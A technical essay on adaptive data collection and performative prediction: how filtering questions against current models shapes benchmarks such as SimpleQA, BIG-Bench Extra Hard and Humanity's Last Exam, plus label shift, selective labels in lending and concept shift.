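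Whether the reversal should change the team's choice depends on how it will use the new data. Each classifier in the table has a different batch, shaped by its own weaknesses. If visitors to the site continue to post equal numbers of harmless and abusive comments, A still makes the fewest errors on those comments. Choosing C makes sense if the team needs a classifier that does well on the collected data, for instance because the next benchmark will consist of them.

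The same caution applies to correcting the scores. In the earlier example, the correction would lower the classifier's accuracy on the site's ordinary comments from 80% to 62%. For a labelling team, the formula may be more useful in reverse. A classifier trained on the shifted batch would give comments in the middle row a 76% chance of being abusive. Multiplying its score for each class by that class's proportion on the site, divided by its proportion in the batch, brings this back to the correct 30%.

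### When the correction changes the next round

Correcting the classifier changes its accuracies, in the example to 27% on harmless comments and 97% on abusive ones. If people collected data in response to the corrected classifier, the rule with τ = −0.1 would make the next batch 99.9% harmless. A classifier corrected for that batch would label every comment harmless, and the following batch would be almost entirely abusive. From then on the data would alternate between the two extremes, much as retraining can alternate forever in the examples by Perdomo and colleagues.

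This doesn't happen with τ = −1. The proportions move only to 45% and 55%, the correction changes none of the classifier's decisions, and the next batch has the same proportions. The problem therefore comes from combining strong reactions with strong corrections. A team could avoid it by basing collection on the uncorrected model's accuracies and using the correction only when making predictions.

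### From simulation to a live benchmark

Demirel and colleagues call their work a first baseline for handling performativity in deep learning. They simulated every shift and did not test a live benchmark. The DBLP bibliography lists the paper only as a 2024 preprint.

Real data is lacking across the field. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another. They explain that such a record would cover only the models that were deployed, and that collecting it could be expensive or even unethical. The ethical objection is weaker for benchmarks than for loans, because a poorly chosen model wastes annotation money rather than denying someone credit.

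A larger problem is that Demirel and colleagues assumed they knew which statistic matters. If annotators respond to something else, such as the topics on which a model fails, an adapter that receives only per-class accuracies may predict badly no matter how many rounds it learns from. The survey calls this misspecification error, as distinct from statistical error, which comes from having too little data. The experiments measured only statistical error, because the simulated collectors followed the same statistic that the adapter received.

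Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Kirev and colleagues proved that if a model can change the data in arbitrary ways, no method can reliably learn a good model from data gathered before deployment. They studied changes in the chance of each label given the input rather than in class proportions. An adapter can also learn from earlier deployments, but it still has to assume that the next round will follow the same pattern.

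Label shift is also a strong assumption for data that people write to fool a model. The simulated rule changes the number of abusive comments but draws them from the same supply as before, whereas real adversarial writers look for abusive comments that the classifier misses. If its accuracy on the new abusive comments were 40% instead of 70%, its overall accuracy on the shifted batch would be 46% instead of 72%, and no one could have predicted that from the exact class proportions alone. In Adversarial NLI, the organisers told each writer which label to aim for, so the class proportions depended partly on those instructions.

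Finally, 200 rounds is ten times as many as Shirali and colleagues had found in any dynamic benchmark. Active learning can run for more rounds. Lewis and Gale's runs, which added four headlines at a time, took about 250 rounds each. But a batch of four gives very little information about class proportions, so a real adapter would have to learn from either a few large rounds or many noisy ones.

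## Benchmarks made of questions that current models fail

The plan for Adversarial NLI was to add a new round whenever models caught up. People who build tests for leading language models now often do this kind of selection only once. They run a few current models, called the filtering models, on candidate questions and keep the ones those models get wrong.

An early example is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from 2022. Its creators started from a large community benchmark and, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, kept 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. Three later tests show how much the selection rules can differ.

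### Three ways to filter

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote each question and then checked the answers of four OpenAI models. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a new question. A second trainer then answered each remaining question without knowing the first trainer's answer, and the question stayed only if the two agreed. OpenAI didn't report how many questions trainers replaced because all four models were right.

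*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), Google's successor to BIG-Bench Hard, filters whole tasks. The best models were scoring above 90% on the old test, so the researchers replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one and kept revising until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. In one task, making the logical expressions longer did not make them harder, because one model was solving them with a line of Python. So the researchers replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

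Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has the strictest rule. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from questions by nearly 1,000 academics and other experts, with prizes of up to $5,000 per question from a $500,000 pool. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would answer incorrectly, of which about 13,000 succeeded. Contributors could alter a question and try again, so the failed attempts represent a smaller number of separate questions. Human reviewers then reduced the 13,000 to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

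| | SimpleQA | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering models | Four from OpenAI, mostly versions of GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini reasoning model | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions |
| A question or task stays if | at least one of four answers is wrong | both models score below 70% on the task | every model is wrong (all but one for multiple choice) |
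| Size | 4,326 questions | 4,520 questions | 2,500 public questions |
| First score of a filtering model | GPT-4o: 38.2% | Reasoning model: 20.2% | GPT-4o: 2.7%; o1: 8.0% |

It matters a great deal whether a benchmark keeps questions that at least one model gets wrong or only those that every model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B try 1,000 candidate questions. Both get 700 right, only A gets another 100 right, only B gets another 50 right, and neither gets the last 150 right.

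| Rule | Questions left | A's correct answers | B's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 800 | 750 |
| Drop if both are right | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Drop if A is right | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| Drop if either is right | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Under SimpleQA's rule (second row), A still leads by 50 questions because both models got the same result on each discarded question. The earlier dispute over unfair rankings concerned the case in the third row. Under HLE's rule, each filtering model loses every question it alone could answer.

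Wei and colleagues worried that SimpleQA might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also tested Anthropic's. They found it reassuring that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, a lower share than GPT-4o did. This check is weaker than the overall scores suggest, because Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and was right on 44.5% of those it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

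### Why the first scores are low

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A benchmark's builders run it once and keep the roughly 500 questions it got wrong, so its score on those questions is 0%. If they ask the same questions again, it scores about 50%, although the model hasn't improved and the questions are no harder than the ones the builders discarded. This is an example of regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because luck contributed to the first result.

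A more realistic model might always get 600 of the questions right, always get 200 wrong, and get the other 200 right half the time. Its true score is 70%. If the builders keep only the questions it fails on one attempt, about 300 remain, and it gets about 50 of them right on the next attempt, or 17%. If they require three failures in a row, about 225 questions remain and the next score is about 6%. Both scores are far below 70% because the builders have removed every question the model always gets right.

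HLE shows the same pattern. Its four main filtering models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when the organisers ran them again on the finished exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls the low scores "partially by design" and attributes the non-zero scores to chance. It also warns that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on those alone could earn almost 5% overall, which is more than GPT-4o scored.

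Chance failures are still common in the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, in groups of four related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but on average they got all four prompts right in 85.8% of groups. Independent errors on 3% of prompts would leave about 89% of groups fully correct (0.97⁴), so much of the shortfall looks like scattered mistakes. A filter that kept every prompt these models failed on one try would probably keep many that they usually get right.

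Regression to the mean matters less for BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Nearly every task has 200 questions, so luck typically moves a task's score by only about three percentage points. The low first scores owe more to Kazemi and colleagues' use of a harmonic mean, which the lowest task scores dominate. The harmonic mean of 90% and 1%, for example, is about 2%. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% by this measure and 23.9% by an ordinary average. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8% and 54.2% respectively.

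Kazemi and colleagues caution that comparisons between the filtering models and others may be unfair until new versions of the filtering models appear. On their main measure, o3-mini scored more than twice as high as the Gemini reasoning model used as a filter. o3-mini may have been the better model, but finding out how much of the gap came from the filter would require testing both on unfiltered tasks.

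### Why wrong answer keys survive

One HLE question concerned a method in which one language model drafts text and another decides which words to accept. It asked what share the second model would accept if the two were the same model. The answer key gave a share of less than 1. According to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer is exactly 1, and the question's author had confused the method with small numerical differences in the hardware. A model that understood the method would have answered 1, and the filter would have counted this as a failure and kept the question.

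A filter that keeps only the questions current models fail will keep almost every question with a wrong answer key and reject most sound questions. If 4% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had wrong keys, and all 2,800 of those passed the filter, they would make up 22% of the 13,000 that passed. Shirali and colleagues' theorem on noisy labels describes the same effect in dynamic benchmarks.

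Human reviewers therefore have to catch the faulty questions that the filter lets through. HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. For SimpleQA, a second trainer had to answer each question independently. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the mismatches to real faults, an error rate of about 3%. The independent check probably explains only part of this low rate, because SimpleQA also had a milder filter and asked for facts that anyone can look up.

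### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

| Audit | Questions | Method | Wrong or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Two samples of 200 | Students solved the questions in full, then discussed errors with authors and organisers | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse, July 2025 | 321 in chemistry and biology | A literature-searching AI agent and outside experts | About 30% |
| Organisers, in reply | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Several expert reviewers | About 18% |
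| Zhai and colleagues, February 2026 | All 2,500 | Experts, with leading models' answers as extra evidence | About a quarter of text questions |

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked official answers from Humanity's Last Exam against published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the research directly contradicted about 30% of these answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

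The organisers replied that a single reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some answers rest on unpublished laboratory experience. In their own review, at least one expert objected to 25% of the questions, close to FutureHouse's result. Discussion among several reviewers still left 18% of the answers in doubt. Discussion can correct a hasty reviewer, but the organisers' standard process also includes a rebuttal from the question's author, who has a stake in keeping the question.

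Scale AI also announced a bounty for reports of major errors. The organisers removed questions that models could answer with a simple web search and promised HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions.

Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, found 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The count of 668 makes the exam look worse than it is, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and the auditors classed questions as uncertain when they lacked the expertise to settle them. Models' scores before and after the revisions allow a better estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed and 7.8 points on all the text questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of them. The other models' scores imply between 24% and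 29%.

This audit may be biased towards the models because their answers helped to flag suspect questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. If the experts sometimes deferred to a wrong answer that several models shared, the corrected scores would be too high. Zhai and colleagues give both original and corrected scores for seven models. Faulty keys had lowered these models' scores, but correcting them didn't change which model ranked best and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie.

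### What the rise in scores can show

Scores on HLE have climbed quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3% in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the uncorrected text questions in early 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools such as web search. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

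Regression to the mean can't explain this climb. The organisers' first published scores came from new attempts after the filtering, so they already include whatever the filtering models regained by luck. New models may also have had an advantage because the organisers didn't select questions against them, but the early evidence suggests it was small. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't a filtering model, scored 8.5% on the text questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%, both close to o1's 8.0%.

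Leaked answers are harder to rule out, because the 2,500 questions are public. The organisers keep a private set partly to check for this. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its overall index, also to prevent gaming. Still, most of the rise is probably real improvement. Leaked answers can't explain the AI-assisted progress that Kelly and colleagues mention on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow.

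A gain on the filtered test can overstate how much a model has improved overall. In the example with models A and B, suppose a new version of A solves 75 of the 150 questions that neither model could answer. Its score on the filtered test rises from 0% to 50%, but its score on all 1,000 candidates rises only from 80% to 87.5%. If the new version also failed 75 questions that A had answered correctly, its overall score would stay at 80%, and the filtered test would still show a gain of 50 points.

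For the same reason, a low first score can't measure how far models are behind people. The filter helped to create that gap by removing the expert questions that models could already answer. Tung Nguyen, who contributed questions, nevertheless told Texas A&M (2026) that the exam is one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence.

Wrong answer keys limit how high a model can score. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and if a quarter are wrong, about 75%. The organisers expect researchers to move to HLE-Rolling when models get near this ceiling. They also say that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including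 the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

### The case for filtering, and some alternatives

Benchmark builders filter out questions that current models can answer because easy questions no longer separate the best models. By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that was once difficult. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in September 2026 because models had saturated it. On HLE, the scores of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested ranged from 20% to 40%. Expert questions are also expensive, so paying for ones that every model can answer would be wasteful. These are strong reasons to filter when the aim is to compare newer models with one another, but they don't justify reading the score as a measure of general ability.

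Filtering questions with models from several companies, as HLE did, spreads the penalty across those models and removes more of the questions that a model failed by chance, but it also makes wrong answer keys a bigger problem. Suppose a pool has 1,000 sound questions that any model answers correctly half the time, plus 20 with wrong keys. Filtering with one model leaves about 500 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, so 4% of the test is faulty. Filtering with six models whose errors are independent leaves only about 16 sound questions, so more than half of the test is faulty. Real models share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but using more models still requires more careful human checking.

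The builders could also keep an unfiltered control set, a random sample of candidate questions set aside before any model sees them. They would check the answers and report scores on both this set and the filtered benchmark. With 500 questions, a score on the control set would usually be accurate to within about four points. Comparing the scores would show how much of a rise on the benchmark extends to ordinary expert questions, and whether a new model had got worse at any of them. Earlier experiments support the idea, because Phang and colleagues could see how much filtering changed the rankings only by comparing them with rankings on the full datasets.

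*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure that uses both human and model answers. One question with a high score asks for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for. A person answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". A question about the director of the highest-grossing film, which GPT-4 answered correctly and a person could not, has a slightly negative score. The measure should also help identify wrong answer keys, since people who know the subject would fail those questions too. Applying it to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), though, would require several specialists in each of more than a hundred subjects.

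**Adaptive choice of questions.** A test could instead keep questions of every difficulty and give each model those that suit its level. In a common statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A question's information about θ is p(1 − p), the same quantity that helps developers choose training problems. A question with p = 0.5 is worth about 13 questions with p = 0.98. Because all models share one scale, their scores stay comparable even when they answer different questions, and no older model decides which questions exist.

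Adaptive testing needs good estimates of each question's difficulty, which come from many models' answers. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published results for 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), but only 39% of the model-question pairs have a result. That is about seven models per question, too few for precise estimates. A question with a wrong answer key would also look extremely hard, so an adaptive test would give it mainly to the strongest models.

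## How adaptive data collection differs from concept shift in tabular data

Adaptive data collection differs from concept shift in that using another model would not change the label of a given example. An exam question or a comment on the website would keep the same label, but a loan's label might change.

This affects what a team is trying to learn. The labelling team wants a classifier for the comments people post, and its choice of training data doesn't change those comments. But the lender wants to predict repayment in a population that reacts to the predictions.

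### When only the sample moves

*Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024) studies methods in which a model and its training data keep changing each other. Active learning is one such method. Another is self-training, in which the model labels new examples and trains on its most confident guesses. In both, the training sample depends on the previous model and the previous sample, while the population and any test set drawn from it stay fixed.

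The main theorem gives a condition under which the model and the sample both settle. Let L limit how strongly the next sample reacts to a change in the current model or the current sample. The process converges to a stable pair if

L(1 + β/γ) < 1

where β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss, as in the retraining theorem for performative prediction. Brown and colleagues found a condition of the same form for populations that depend on their own past. Since β is never smaller than γ, L has to be below 0.5.

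Few labelling teams would meet this condition. If a team replaces a random 10% of its comments each round, any difference between two possible starting samples is still 90% as large after one round, so L is at least 0.9. To get L below 0.5, the team would have to replace more than half of its comments every round. The process may still settle when L is higher, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

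Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer also proved that a method which only adds data never converges. Their definition of convergence requires the sample size to settle too, so the composition of the data can still stabilize under such a method. In the earlier example of a dataset that grew by batches with 40% abuse, the share of abuse reaches 35% after ten batches and approaches 40%. As the composition changes less and less, a model trained on the data may also change very little.

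Their other result for active learning concerns hard labels, which call a comment either abusive or harmless, whereas a soft label might record that 70% of annotators called it abusive. With hard labels, a tiny change in the model can switch the selection to a neighbouring comment with the opposite label, so the next sample changes abruptly. The theory therefore guarantees convergence only for soft labels, and only if the method also removes old data, keeps L low enough and makes its choices partly at random or smooths them in some other way. Ordinary uncertainty sampling adds data, collects hard labels and always takes the comments nearest 0.5, so it meets none of these requirements, though it may still converge.

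Settling also doesn't prove that a model is good. In the example with four groups of comments, uncertainty sampling settled on a cut-off that made twice as many errors as the best one. The theory shows that a stable model is close to an optimal one, but "optimal" here refers to the error on the training data that the method selected. Rodemann and Bailie remark that reaching such an optimum is not very surprising when the algorithm can change the data.

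### How far the sample can drift

Rodemann and Bailie therefore asked how well the final model does on the original population. Their argument adds up two distances. The first is the distance between the population and the random sample with which the team starts. The second is how far the method can then move that sample. After T rounds, the second distance is at most

(1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹) × (m/n) × D

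Here n is the size of the starting sample, m is the number of examples that the first round changes, and D is the greatest possible distance between two examples. The factor r limits how much one round can stretch or shrink a difference between two samples. The gap between the model's training loss and its true loss is at most the sum of the two distances, multiplied by a constant that measures how steeply the loss varies with the data.

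With 1,000 starting labels, 10 changes in the first round and r = 0.5, the sample can move by at most 2% of D. The bound rises to 10% with r = 0.9 and to 100% with r = 0.99, where it no longer restricts the sample. For a method that adds one example at a time, the conditions in *Reciprocal Learning* imply that r is (n − 1)/n, or 0.999 in this case. The bound is then about 9.5% of D after 100 rounds and approaches D in the long run.

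The first distance can also be large. When each example consists of many numbers, it shrinks very slowly as the amount of data grows. With 20 numbers per example, halving this part of the bound takes about a million times as much data.

These bounds are loose because the theory assumes nothing about the examples the method adds. It does not account for the possibility that new labels bring the sample closer to the population, which is the purpose of active learning. Rodemann and Bailie acknowledge that the bounds are not tight when annotators supply true labels, and recommend using the bounds when there is reason to distrust the labels.

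### When the population moves too

*Performative Learning Theory*, by Rodemann and colleagues, extends this analysis to predictions that change the sample, the population or both. In the worst case, the sample and the population react in opposite ways. In the paper's routing example, test users in San Francisco would act in ways that make the app's predictions come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area would act in ways that make them wrong. The app would then look increasingly accurate on its test users while becoming less accurate for everyone else.

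The bounds grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. If a job centre uses its predictions to find training places for more people, its records become less reliable for predicting how new job seekers would fare.

They illustrated the trade-off with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3.0%) had at least one changed entry two weeks later. The bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the model's true loss exceeds its training loss by at most 0.30. The changed entries account for 0.29 of this, and the limited sample size for 0.01. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone has a loss of 0.69 by the same measure, so the guarantee is weak even though few people's data changed.

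The figures show how the formula behaves, not what a real model did. A real application would need records of past predictions, which Rodemann and colleagues say are usually unavailable. Some of the 1,816 changes may have been unrelated to any prediction.

The first model, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest theoretical guarantee of the successive models, which is a practical reason to prefer it. The later rounds are still useful for estimating how many people react. If 3.0% of a random sample this large reacted, the team could be 95% confident that at most 3.1% of the population would. This estimate would not work for the routing app if drivers in San Francisco react differently from drivers elsewhere.

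### Deriving the shift from the selection rule

When only the sample moves, the rule for selecting examples determines the kind of shift. Let s(x, y) be the relative chance that the team keeps an example with input x and label y. The collected data then have the distribution

P′(x, y) = s(x, y) P(x, y) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If selection depends only on the input, s is the same for every label of a given comment. The chance of label y for that comment in the new data is

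P′(y|x) = s(x) P(x, y) / [s(x) P(x)] = P(y|x)

If selection depends only on the features x, the selection rule cancels out of P′(y|x), the label distribution in the selected sample, and leaves P(y|x). Choosing comments by their scores, as in active learning, therefore causes covariate shift in the training sample, even if the scores come from a bad model. If selection depends only on the class y, the rule cancels out of P′(x|y) and leaves P(x|y), which is label shift.

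| Selection depends on | What stays fixed | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | The chance of each label for a given input | Covariate shift |
| Class only | The mix of inputs within each class | Label shift |
| Group only | Everything within each group | A change in group proportions |
| Input and label together | Nothing in general | Depends on the labels |

Choosing examples by group can change P(y|x) if the group isn't one of the classifier's inputs. Suppose comments containing a certain word are abusive 60% of the time in dialect A and 10% of the time in dialect B. If both dialects supply equally many such comments, 35% of them are abusive. If the team collecting the data takes 80% of them from B instead, the figure falls to 20%. A classifier that receives the dialect as an input can learn a separate rate for each dialect, and choosing by group is then a special case of choosing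 by input.

In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use the first two rules to create shifts deliberately. They train a model for tabular data on artificial tables, sampling rows by their features to create covariate shift or by their labels to create label shift. In a third method, they sample by features within each class while keeping the class proportions fixed. This resembles Adversarial NLI, where writers received a target label and looked for inputs with that label that the model would misjudge.

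### Choosing by error when annotators disagree

A team that keeps only the comments a model misclassifies selects on both input and label. If each comment has only one possible label, this selection changes the mix of comments but not P(y|x), because a comment either enters the data with that label or stays out.

Suppose that 90 of 100 annotators call a comment harmless, and the model agrees with them. The team discards those 90 labels as correct predictions and keeps the other 10, which are all "abusive". The chance of the label "abusive" for this comment rises from 10% to 100%, even though no annotator changed their mind. A model trained on the errors alone would learn the opposite of the majority's view. Mixing in ordinary data weakens the effect. If the team adds the 10 errors to 100 ordinary labels for the same comment, 20 of the 110 labels (18%) are "abusive".

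Checking the labels also helps, but mostly when there is a clear majority. If each checker has a 10% chance of calling a comment abusive, that label passes Adversarial NLI's checking rule only 2.8% of the time. A comment that divides annotators equally passes far more often, and only with the label the model didn't predict, so that label's share rises from 50% among annotators to 100% in the collected data.

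### Label shift also changes P(y|x)

Choosing by class leaves P(x|y) fixed, but it usually changes P(y|x) as well. Take a comment that has a 60% chance of being abusive when the two classes are equally common. Its odds of being abusive are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the team then collects 80% abusive comments and 20% harmless ones, the odds become

1.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 6

which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

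Demirel and colleagues overlook this in one proposition, which assumes that P(y|x) is unaffected even though its proof changes P(y|x). If the assumption held for the comment above, its score of 0.6 would still be right, and raising it to 0.86 would be a mistake. The assumption is compatible with label shift only when every input has one certain label, because a probability of 0 or 1 stays the same whatever the class proportions. In that case, an accurate classifier needs no correction.

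Correcting the class scores requires P(x|y) to stay fixed and is sound under that assumption, so the proposition looks like a slip in how the paper states its conditions. It still shows how easily the terms can mislead. A change in P(y|x) may mean that borrowers default more often because of the model, or only that a team collected data on more defaulters. To tell which, a researcher has to ask what would have happened to the same borrower under a different model.

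### Reweighting and causal evidence

Importance weighting can correct for how a team selected its data if the team knows each example's probability of being selected and that probability was never zero. Rodemann and Bailie trace the idea to a 1952 proof by Horvitz and Thompson. A team that selected examples by class or group can also restore the original proportions if it knows them.

If 90 of 100 annotators agree with the model and a team keeps only the model's errors, no weighting of the remaining 10 labels can represent the missing 90. The team could avoid this by keeping the labels that agreed with the model too, much as Adversarial NLI's training set includes failed attempts to fool the model. Weighting is also harder when people write the examples themselves, because nobody knows how likely a person was to write a particular sentence.

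Even knowing the selection probabilities exactly would not be enough for the lender. Suppose 30 of 100 similar borrowers default at a high interest rate, and only 20 of them would have defaulted at a low one. The lender's records show 30 defaults, and weighting changes how much each record counts without changing its outcome. The lender also needs evidence of how the interest rate affects default, such as the comparisons of similar applicants described earlier.

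Adaptive data collection and concept shift therefore require different records. A labelling team should store the probability with which it selected each comment. A lender should store the prediction it made for each applicant and the interest rate it charged. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, whose method needs those stored predictions, call for a change in standard data collection. A lender that also chooses which applicants to accept needs both kinds of record.

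### Loans that the bank refused

A bank knows the income and debts of everyone who applies, but it finds out who repays only among the people it accepts. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Lending is the standard example of concept shift, but these missing outcomes are a sampling problem. If the bank accepts people based only on their recorded features x, then P(y|x) among accepted applicants with given features is the same as among all applicants with those features.

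Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can ruin retraining even when the model has no effect on anyone. In their counterexample, everyone would repay. A single feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts a chance of repayment of

1/(1 + e^(−θx))

where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum B. The bank accepts everyone for whom θx is at least 0.

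With complete data, the best θ is 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying, so the bank accepts everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the bank accepts only the applicants with x = 1. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, B. If B is 3, the model gives these applicants a 95% chance of repaying and the others a 5% chance. The bank refuses the others, who make up 90% of applicants and would all have repaid, so it never collects a record that could correct the mistake. Uncertainty sampling can also fail to collect the records that would correct its model.

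The example is extreme partly because the model is so simple. It cannot rate both kinds of applicant as safe, since raising one prediction lowers the other. A more flexible model could, but the bank's records would contain no evidence about applicants with x = −1, so its prediction for them would be a guess.

Weights are no help here either, because refused applicants had no chance of selection. Valdrighi and colleagues instead ask what range of repayment rates is plausible for them. Their method has four steps:

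1. Assume a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between two people, given how far apart their features are.
2. For each refused applicant, use the accepted applicants from all rounds to work out the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment.
3. Train the next model on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and on an approximately worst-case loss for the refused ones.
4. Deploy the model, collect new repayments and repeat.

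For example, suppose the chance of repayment can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance. If accepted applicants with certain features repay 50% of the time, a refused applicant one unit away has a chance between 35% and 65%. Other accepted applicants may narrow this range. The expected loss on the refused applicant is linear in the unknown chance, so it is highest at one end of the range. The method uses a smooth formula that is never below the loss at either end.

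The models need not converge, but they eventually stay within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model that complete data would produce. Here η is the factor εβ/γ from the retraining theorem and must be below 1, and κ is the largest gap that the missing labels can cause in one round. κ shrinks when the bank refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points, with ends at roughly 16% and 24%. The method came closer to the stable model than any alternative, including training only on accepted applicants. Reusing data from earlier deployments in a different way gave almost the same results as training only on accepted applicants.

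The weak point is the assumed limit, because the bank cannot learn it from accepted applicants alone. Setting it 50% too high increased the final distance from the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.16, but some true chances can then lie outside the assumed range, so the guarantee may fail. The loss after deployment was 0.336 in every case, so at least in this simulation a wrong limit did little practical harm. In a further test, the researchers estimated the limit from a small number of applicants whom the simulated bank accepted at random.

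The main simulation also left out the problem with interest rates. Decisions changed people's credit scores, but the chance of repayment at a given score stayed the same. An extension of the theory covers cases where that chance changes, by widening the plausible range more when the old and new models differ more. In the earlier lending example, raising the prediction by 10 percentage points raised the default rate by 4. A repayment rate observed under a model whose predictions were 10 points lower could therefore be off by 4 points in either direction. Old records can still help such a bank, but they become less informative as its model changes.

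### Is concept shift mainly a problem of tabular data?

Demirel and colleagues claim that concept shift is rarer in images and text than in tabular data. A plausible reason is that the input determines the label less fully in tabular data. People can usually tell from a photograph whether it contains a dog, but a row in a bank's table leaves out most of what determines whether someone repays. If something unrecorded changes, such as job security, applicants with the same recorded features will start to default at a different rate.

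Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, provide some evidence on the part of the claim about tabular data. They assembled 15 real prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will return to hospital or a borrower will repay a loan. In each task, the training and test data come from different settings, such as different regions, schools or types of insurance. They tested 19 methods, including several designed to cope with shifts.

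The accuracy of a well-tuned standard model fell by anywhere from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at other schools would answer their next question correctly. The drop was larger where the proportions of the two labels had changed more (correlation 0.71), but it had no clear relation to measured concept shift. Gardner and colleagues also found tentative signs that covariate shift explained more of the remaining drop than concept shift did.

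This correlation is weak evidence against the idea that concept shift is the typical problem in tables, because the measure behind it includes any change in P(y), whatever its cause. In the lending example, the default rate rose from 20% to 33% purely because of concept shift, and the benchmark's measure would have counted that as a change in label proportions. Gardner and colleagues say that nearly all real shifts mix the three kinds, and they didn't set out to separate them. They also chose only tasks on which standard models lost accuracy, so the collection cannot show how common any kind of shift is.

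The benchmark also cannot measure how often models cause concept shift, because no model caused these shifts. For example, one hospital's patients differ from another's whether or not either hospital uses predictions. Since all 15 tasks are tabular, the results do not show whether concept shift is rarer in images and text.

Text can undergo concept shift, as when a website changes its rules on abuse. A model can also cause concept shift. Suppose a site predicts from a post's wording how many people will share it, then shows the posts with the highest predictions to more users. The same post will get more shares if the model rates it highly, just as the same borrower is more likely to default at a higher interest rate.

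Much adaptive data collection uses tabular data. For example, the experiments on sampling from the worst-off group used hospital records. Choosing which old records a doctor should review would not change what happened to those patients. So the format of the data is a poor guide to the kind of shift. A better guide is whether the label already exists when the model makes its prediction or depends on what people do afterwards.

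Testing the claim properly would require data on the same kinds of input collected under several deployed models, for text and images as well as tables, and a record of which prediction each person received. TableShift uses data from hospitals, schools and surveys, and compares places and groups of people rather than deployed models.
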